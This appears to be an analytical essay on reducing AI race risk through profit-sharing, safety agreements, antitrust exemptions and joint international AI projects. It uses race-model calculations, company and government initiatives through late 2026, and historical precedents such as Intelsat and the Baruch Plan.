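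The 2013 race model suggests that the details of such an agreement would matter a lot. Suppose capabilities are public, OpenAI is 0.2 behind a rival and both have an enmity of 0.5. If they race, the rival chooses a safety level of 0.4 and OpenAI gets 0.2 on average. If OpenAI keeps its promise not to race and the rival takes full precautions, OpenAI gets 0.5. But once the rival has slowed down, OpenAI could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.8 and get almost 0.8 on average. To remove this temptation, the rival would have to give OpenAI 60% of its private prize. The rival would still get 0.7, compared with 0.4 from racing.

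Assistance could work better than a payment. If OpenAI lent its researchers and computers to the rival, OpenAI would have little left to race with, and the gap between them would widen. Once the gap reached 0.5, the rival could take full precautions without paying OpenAI anything.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether a project is safety-conscious and has the right values, so if its leaders distrust a rival, they can conclude that it doesn't qualify. The promise is therefore least likely to help when enmity comes from fear or dislike.

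Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has suggested that a leading developer could make agreements with its rivals, from sharing some information to merging fully. In his example, rivals could also hold equity in the leading developer, a fictional company called Magma, which would give them a reason to cooperate. Magma could then spend more effort on safety, with less fear that a careless competitor was catching up.

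In this example, the companies that are behind receive the equity. In the 2013 model, a laggard's stake in the leader improves safety more than the leader's stake in a laggard does.

A merger could raise safety more than a small ownership stake could. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second company in capability and 0.3 ahead of the third. If the leader merges with the second company, it can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, even if the merged company is no more capable than the leader was. If the third company were as close behind as the second, the merger would not raise the safety level.

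How generous such deals need to be depends on why companies race. Developers rarely know what a rival would do with very powerful AI, so they may have little basis for thinking their own victory would be better for the world. If they race mainly out of ambition, a modest incentive might be enough to make them cooperate. But the contest experiments described earlier don't show how strongly people want to come first.

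### What the companies have done so far

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They exchanged information, but no money changed hands and neither gained a say over the other's decisions. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests came too late to prevent the release of a flawed model. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of competition regulators. Tests before release would be more useful for safety, but they would also show each company how far the other's development had progressed.

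Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that funds safety research. In 2025 they agreed to share some information through it, though few details are public.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began to plan more ambitious cooperation. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call.

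The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted a body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

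Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration.

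The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. An Authority that could delay a member's release would give rivals some joint control over precautions, while one that could only publish standards would mostly spread information. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself, according to 李's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

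On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
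- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the other three and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but not a fine. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but none gained a say in another's decisions. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed.

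The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Shares money | Shares control | Shares information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter promise | Only if a later agreement includes payment | Yes, if OpenAI gives up its own race | Yes, through the assistance |
| Rivals' equity in a leading developer | Yes | Only with votes or other rights | Not by itself |
| Cross-tests in 2025 | No | No | Yes |
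| Planned Standards Authority | No | Undecided | Yes |
| White House accord | No | No | A little, through regular meetings |

So far, the companies have shared safety information but kept their profits and decisions separate. The planned Authority is the only recent arrangement that might go further.

### What US law allows

US law treats ownership ties and agreements separately. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers and share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It can apply to a small stake, but it exempts shares that a company buys purely as an investment and does not use to weaken competition. This exemption makes non-voting shares easier to defend than voting shares.

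A merger between leading developers would be much harder to defend. Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the market, so the sum of their squared percentage shares is 2,500. If two of them merge, the sum rises to 3,750. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the total above 1,800.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally prohibits the same person from serving as a director or officer of two large competing companies. Two AI developers therefore couldn't coordinate their safety decisions by putting the same people on both boards.

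Agreements between competitors come under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A safety benefit may not count in that comparison. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

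More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international system to control the pace of development. The signatories acknowledge that no company is in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This creates a legal problem, because companies are safest from prosecution under competition law when they act independently.

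Felstead shows this with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. The legal risk depends on what makes the companies pause.

| Why companies pause | Legal risk under section 1 |
|---|---|
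| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract with one another | High, because a court may see a restriction on output |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor, which can tell all of them to pause | Considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law or regulation requires it | None |

A voluntary pause is legally safe, but each company can end it whenever it sees an advantage. A contract might not bind them any better, because courts generally don't enforce illegal contracts. A company that broke the agreement might therefore escape punishment, while customers sued the companies that had kept it.

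OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it has the same difficulty. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival requires its consent. Felstead thinks a court might treat the resulting deal as an illegal agreement to restrict output, depending on its terms.

Joint research carries less legal risk. Congress passed the first version of what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984, three years before SEMATECH began. Under this law, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that develop standards. Companies that notify the authorities can also limit their potential damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount.

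However, the Act does not protect agreements to restrict output or divide markets. It also requires a contract, and Just Security argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving safety work. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a proposed agreement, but a reply often takes months and doesn't stop private lawsuits.

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation, including cross-testing and sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. Fear of an investigation might still discourage it. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for a special waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. That view is plausible for testing standards but much less so for a joint slowdown.

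### The European Union's rules

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but it covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%, and it does not cover agreements that limit output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might well exceed that share together and would then have to justify their agreement under the general exception.

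EU merger control covers deals that give one company control of another, so it usually does not cover a small, purely financial stake in a rival. General competition rules still apply.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that follow these rules become more careful at the same time without having to make an agreement with each other.

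### Proposed exemptions for safety work

Felstead proposes changing the 1984 research law to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review. Another proposal is modeled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law.

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption that includes both ideas, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers risks such as AI-assisted weapons, loss of human control and the theft of models by hostile states. Companies could exchange information about these risks. They could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they first told the Attorney General which risk they were addressing and what they planned to limit.

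In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. They would also need internal controls to prevent the shared information from being used for other purposes. The exemption for sharing information explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing markets and exchanging prices or costs.

The part about delays is less strict. Companies would have to notify the Attorney General but not wait for approval, and the notice would be exempt from disclosure. The explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies only to the part about sharing information. The wording protects information and help that companies exchange to coordinate a delay, but a court might have to decide whether it also protects the promise to delay.

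Schiff and Banks introduced a separate version later that month. It would let the Attorney General ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). In mid-September, Claims Journal reported that no AI proposal was likely to pass Congress before the end of the year.

### The objection from concentrated power

Cooperation among the largest developers could raise prices and shut out smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. 李 reports a similar worry that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models.

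Fewer developers would also mean fewer people controlling a very powerful technology, which could increase the enmity of the companies left outside. In the merger example above, the leader raised its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 by merging with the second company. If fear of the merged company raised the third company's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would fall back to 0.4.

Supporters of narrow exemptions reply that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else. Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent. The argument is convincing for information about dangerous flaws, because companies can share it without discussing prices or release dates.

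The security justification is weaker for delays, because a delay can protect profits as well as the public. Suppose three companies each earn $2 billion a month from their current models, and competition from new models would reduce this to $1.5 billion. If all three delayed the new models for six months, each would earn an extra $3 billion, whether or not those models were dangerous. This would give a dishonest company a reason to exaggerate the danger, and a company that had acted only for security might struggle to prove it. Letting an independent evaluator decide when a pause starts and ends would reduce both problems.

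The reply fails for agreements that lower enmity by sharing profits. If two companies split their profits, each gains less by taking customers from the other. That weaker incentive to compete makes the race safer in the 2013 model, and it is also why competition authorities object to such agreements. The Schiff–Banks exemption would not cover them, since sharing profits is neither an exchange of information nor a delay.

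Companies could try to limit the harm by sharing only extraordinary profits. Suppose two developers agreed to split any profits above $500 billion a year. A company earning $30 billion would still keep every dollar it gained by lowering its prices, so today's customers would lose little. But each company would have less reason to be first with a product that could earn more than $500 billion a year. The agreement is meant to reduce competition on innovation, and a court could reasonably see it that way.

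An enforceable pause could avoid this conflict, because it can work without lowering enmity. In the example with its rival, OpenAI could get almost 0.8 by breaking a pause and 0.5 by keeping it. A penalty that took 37.5% of its gains from winning would remove the incentive to break the pause, and neither company would need a share of the other's profits. If OpenAI's enmity were 1, however, it would get nothing by keeping the pause, and only a penalty that took all its gains would be enough. A winner with very powerful AI might also refuse to pay, so regulators would need to detect a violation before the company finished building that AI.

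## International joint projects between rival states

Unlike companies, states such as the United States and China cannot be fined for breaking an agreement to pause. Some researchers have therefore proposed that rival states build advanced AI together, or at least own parts of the same project.

### Why states are harder to reassure than companies

A company that loses a race to build AI may go bankrupt, while a state that loses may fear for its independence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes two threats to the independence of countries without advanced AI of their own. If they buy AI from a leading state, that state can copy their data or threaten to cut off their access. If they don't buy it, they may fall behind economically and militarily.

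Sharing profits does little to address fears of domination. In the earlier calculations, if such fear accounts for 0.8 of an enmity of 1 and capabilities are public, splitting the money equally between two states lowers the chance of disaster only from 67% to 63%.

Experts disagree about how much a state would lose. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very powerful AI is unlikely to make a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival safe, or to provide a perfect defence against one. If so, a nuclear-armed loser would keep its independence, and its enmity should be well below 1. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected a rival's AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons might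 still attack first.

States also have no court to enforce a promise to share. If each state thinks the winner has a 50% chance of sharing, the equal split in the example lowers the risk only to 65%.

### From a shared laboratory to shared ownership

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. The name covers several ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions one version that would provide computing power for any large AI project and another that would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine. A more ambitious version would take over much of the development of the most advanced AI. Such a project could be more legitimate than one run by a single country or company, and it might be easier to keep safe and secure than many separate projects.

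*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a narrower project that would do only safety research, with its own computing power and access to leading developers' models. It could make AI safer without ending the race, though in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, better safety research can also make states more willing to deploy.

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a CERN for AI would not by itself stop anyone else from building AI, and that theft would be hard to prevent at a laboratory with staff from many countries. CERN doesn't have this problem, because rivals gain little by stealing particle physics research. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could work as fast as a company.

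In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a joint project between states that would replace all others. Member states would ban everyone except MAGIC from training AI models above a set amount of computing power. Cloud companies would block other developers' larger training runs, and members would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. MAGIC itself would have to stop if it couldn't prove that its models were safe. Members would share scientific discoveries first and economic gains later. The proposal does not specify a formula for dividing them or how many votes each state would have.

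*Taking control* (2023) explains that the limit on everyone else's computing power would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a team with no rivals has no reason to cut its precautions. But a state that secretly continued its own project could overtake a careful consortium, and better algorithms would make this easier by reducing the computing power needed to build powerful AI. Hausenloy and colleagues admit this problem and accept that one central laboratory might try fewer approaches to safety than many separate ones.

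The limit is also difficult to set. States will want to exceed a limit that is low enough to be certainly safe, because they could do useful work above it. But if the limit is so high that nobody knows whether models above it are safe, MAGIC could cause a disaster too. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ computing operations, which leading models passed long ago. They don't address whether states would agree to the ban.

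### An "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes a model based on Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran a global satellite network. Its members invested in the network, paid to use it and received a return. Their votes depended on how much they used it, so the United States had the most. MacAskill and Hadshar think this model is more realistic for AI than one that gives every country an equal vote, because the United States would be more likely to accept it.

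MacAskill later drafted a treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The draft divides the shares as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other founders
- 10% for all countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join
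- 23% for sale to other countries, companies and individuals

Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their shares. Votes would also be proportional to shares, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The project would reduce racing in two ways. Members would stop training the most advanced models anywhere else, which should give the project enough of a lead to slow down when necessary. Countries outside it would receive money, access to AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but only if they also stopped training such models. With that promise, the offer addresses their fear of domination as well as the loss of money.

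China could join, but not as a founder. If it bought every share on sale and received its part of the 10%, it would hold about 24%. It would then share in the profits but could not block even a major decision on its own. This might satisfy a state that mainly wanted money, but one that feared American control would have much less reason to stop its own project.

The other founding countries would also need protection from the United States. MacAskill suggests placing half of the data centres in those countries and giving every founder access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and at least two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. These measures could work without a court, though a state that already had an unencrypted copy could ignore the encryption. The switches would also let an unhappy partner threaten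 to stop the project for reasons unrelated to safety.

MacAskill prefers this plan to the alternatives but is not confident in it. The project could be slow and bureaucratic, and more partners could make secrets harder to protect. A monopoly on such powerful AI could also be abused.

### Buying shares in existing companies

Bostrom's open global investment model would keep AI development in companies and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. The model could involve one leading company or several. Bostrom's main example is an American company in which any foreign country, including a rival such as China, could own up to perhaps 20% of the shares. This is the international counterpart of the proposals for US government stakes described earlier.

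The company could issue shares with different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives an example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests reserving the classes with more votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. A shareholder could then have a large claim on profits but very little control. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, a country that owned 20% of the company would have less than 2% of the votes.

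Bostrom argues that foreign owners would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it, and that political and business leaders who owned shares personally would have a reason to oppose seizing it. The race model supports the first argument only weakly. Suppose China has an enmity of 1 and is 0.2 behind an American company, and both sides' capabilities are public. If China cared only about money, a 20% stake would let the company raise its safety level from 0.20 to 0.25. If four-fifths of China's enmity came from fear, the same stake would let the company raise its safety level only to 0.21.

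Bostrom accepts that shares would not currently persuade rivals to give up their own projects. The American government might restrict sales of the most powerful AI, so even a well-paid shareholder could end up without the technology. He thinks shares might matter more if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous, since a state already close to stopping might then need only a small additional reason.

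The model also depends on investors believing that the host country will respect their property. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres abroad and cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending approval, so no single country could stop them but a large group could.

An advantage of this model is that it could start immediately. Anthropic's listing has already brought one developer closer to it. But if several companies remain, a foreign government's shares in one of them don't stop the others from racing. And if the government helps one company absorb the rest, as Bostrom's single-company version allows, that company could become powerful enough to ignore its smaller shareholders.

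### A project without the superpowers

Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized countries pool their computers, researchers and data to build advanced AI without the United States or China. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion, more than most countries can afford alone. Members could share the resulting models equally or receive rights in proportion to their contributions.

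This would reduce competition among the members, but it would not give the United States or China a share in anything. The project could make the race more dangerous by adding a third competitor. In the 2013 model, a third equally promising team can raise the risk from 67% to 75%. A project that was far behind would add much less risk. Abecassis and colleagues hope that the project would make other developers more responsible, because they would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety.

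The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Owners | Votes | Division of gains | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Member states | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Continue unless states agree to stop |
| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Shared fairly among members | Banned above a computing limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States 52%, others 48% | By shares, with a higher threshold for major decisions | By shares | Stop if their countries join or want the benefits |
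| Open global investment | Investors and governments worldwide | By type of share | By shares | Continue in the basic version |
| Mid-sized countries' project | Member states | To be agreed | Equal or by contribution | Continue |

States that distrust each other too much for any of these arrangements could still agree on narrower rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Members would not share profits or technology, but they would have less reason to fear a rival's commercial progress because they could tell it wasn't military.

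### Earlier joint projects

States have built important technologies together. A joint project is evidence that sharing reduces enmity if the partners were rivals when it began and became less hostile because of it. It is most relevant to an AI race if it also replaced their separate efforts. None of the well-known cases clearly meets all three conditions.

| Project | Were the partners rivals? | Did it replace separate efforts? | What happened to hostility? |
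|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | It would have, but they never agreed | It rose |
| CERN, 1954 | Some had fought each other in the Second World War | No | It had already fallen |
| Intelsat, 1964 | No, they were mostly allies | Largely, at first | It was already low |
| Urenco, 1971 | No, they were allies | Yes | It was already low |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | Yes | No | It had already begun to fall, and later rose |
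| International Space Station, 1993 onwards | They had been until shortly before | Yes, for space stations | It had already fallen, and later rose |

The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to a joint AI project between the United States and China. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to power plants. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected that no country could veto punishments for violations. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing a bomb while it was behind and the United States kept its advantage. China could raise the same objection to MAGIC or an Intelsat for AGI.

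Intelsat shows that a dominant country may share control when it doesn't have to. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it wanted to win support from other countries during the Cold War. Forethought reports that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, so it had to persuade some of its partners. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

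Intelsat's partners were American allies, though, and the European members joined partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival network. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a small competing system in 1971. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that allies can share a valuable technology than that sharing can end a race between enemies. MacAskill and Hadshar also note that AI is far more important militarily than satellite communications, which would make states less willing to share it.

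Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power plants, combined separate national programmes. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop the technology together, and each country's government or industry held a third of the company. A joint project can also spread dangerous technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole designs that helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. A similar theft from an AI project could create a new competitor.

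CERN brought together scientists from countries that had recently been at war. But West Germany was already cooperating with its former enemies on coal and steel when CERN began, and members kept their own physics laboratories. Each member has one vote, and the founding agreement rules out military work. In 2024, after decades of shared science, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine.

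The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in space only after the race to the Moon was over. President Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the Moon in 1963, but the two countries continued to compete until American astronauts landed there in 1969. An American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in 1975, during a period of better relations. After relations worsened, the United States let the two countries' agreement on space cooperation lapse in 1982.

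Russia joined the International Space Station project in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and it and the United States merged their plans for separate stations. The two countries have kept running the station together throughout the war in Ukraine, partly because each side's equipment depends on the other's. This suggests that a joint project can survive renewed hostility if neither partner can easily continue alone, but not that the project prevents hostility. China, which American law largely excludes from working with NASA, built its own station.

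The projects might have reduced enmity, since relations might have been even worse without them. But the successful projects mostly began after hostility had fallen or among states that were already friendly. A joint AI project between the United States and China would have to begin under much harder conditions.

### Whose interests should a shared AI serve?

If two states did agree to own one AI system, they would still have to decide how much weight it should give each state's interests. An obvious option is fixed weights, such as 50% each. The economist John Harsanyi showed that fixed weights are efficient if the owners have the same beliefs about what will happen. A policy is efficient if no other policy would make one owner better off, judged by its own beliefs, without making the other worse off, judged by the other's beliefs.

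Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixed weights are generally not efficient if the owners have different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

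The efficient policy includes a bet between the owners. More generally, the system should multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the system observes. An owner who predicts events better therefore gains influence over time.

The same rule could apply to a joint AI project, because the proof covers any agent that acts for several owners, including an organisation. Suppose two states start with equal weights, and the project tests its AI for signs of deception. State A puts the chance of finding a warning sign at 60%, and state B puts it at 20%. If the test finds one, their weights become 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so A has 75% of the total. If it finds nothing, B has 67%. Two independent warning signs in a row would give A 90%.

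This could make the project safer if the state that expected trouble also wanted more precautions, because that state would gain influence as evidence of danger appeared. Joining would also be more attractive than under a permanent equal split, because each state expects to have more than half the weight after the first test. A expects 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 33% = 58%, and B also expects 58%, because it thinks a clean result is likely.

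A and B can't both be right, and the loser may want to leave. If the test finds a warning sign, B's weight falls to 25%, and B may prefer to build its own AI. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the owners keep to it after learning who has won the bet. Since no court could hold two states to the contract, the states might agree that neither weight could fall below 40%. A would then expect a weight of 52% after the first test and B 56%, so both would still do better than with an equal split, and the loser would have less reason to leave.

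Before joining, a state should also ask why its rival expects something different. The proof assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But states keep secrets, so a rival that is eager to bet may have better information. A state that mainly fears domination might also reject the efficient policy, because a wrong prediction could leave its rival in control of a very powerful AI.

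### What governments were doing in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI but have not agreed to build it together. At a White House summit in September 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for safeguards while President Trump resisted limits on development, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

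In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government explained how this would work.

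These agreements could reduce fear if they worked, but they don't give either country a share of the other's gains or a vote on its precautions. The United States also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. In the race model, limits that widen the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.3 let the leader be more careful. But if they also raise the laggard's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38.

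In July 2026, China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries. Its members include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and it is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Under its founding agreement, the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The members plan to cooperate on using and governing AI, not to own the most advanced systems together.

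European countries have come closest to joint development. On 2 December 2026, the French president's office announced a public–private AI research initiative called EFAI (Élysée, 2026, *L'Europe lance EFAI*). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that seven countries are taking part in the non-profit laboratory, which will use public computing time and has €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

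The laboratory resembles the project that Abecassis and colleagues proposed, but its budget is small compared with the $2.8 billion they projected a single leading training run would cost in 2027. The laboratory also aims to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese AI, and its partners are already friendly. It may keep them from racing one another, but it gives the United States and China no new reason to slow down.
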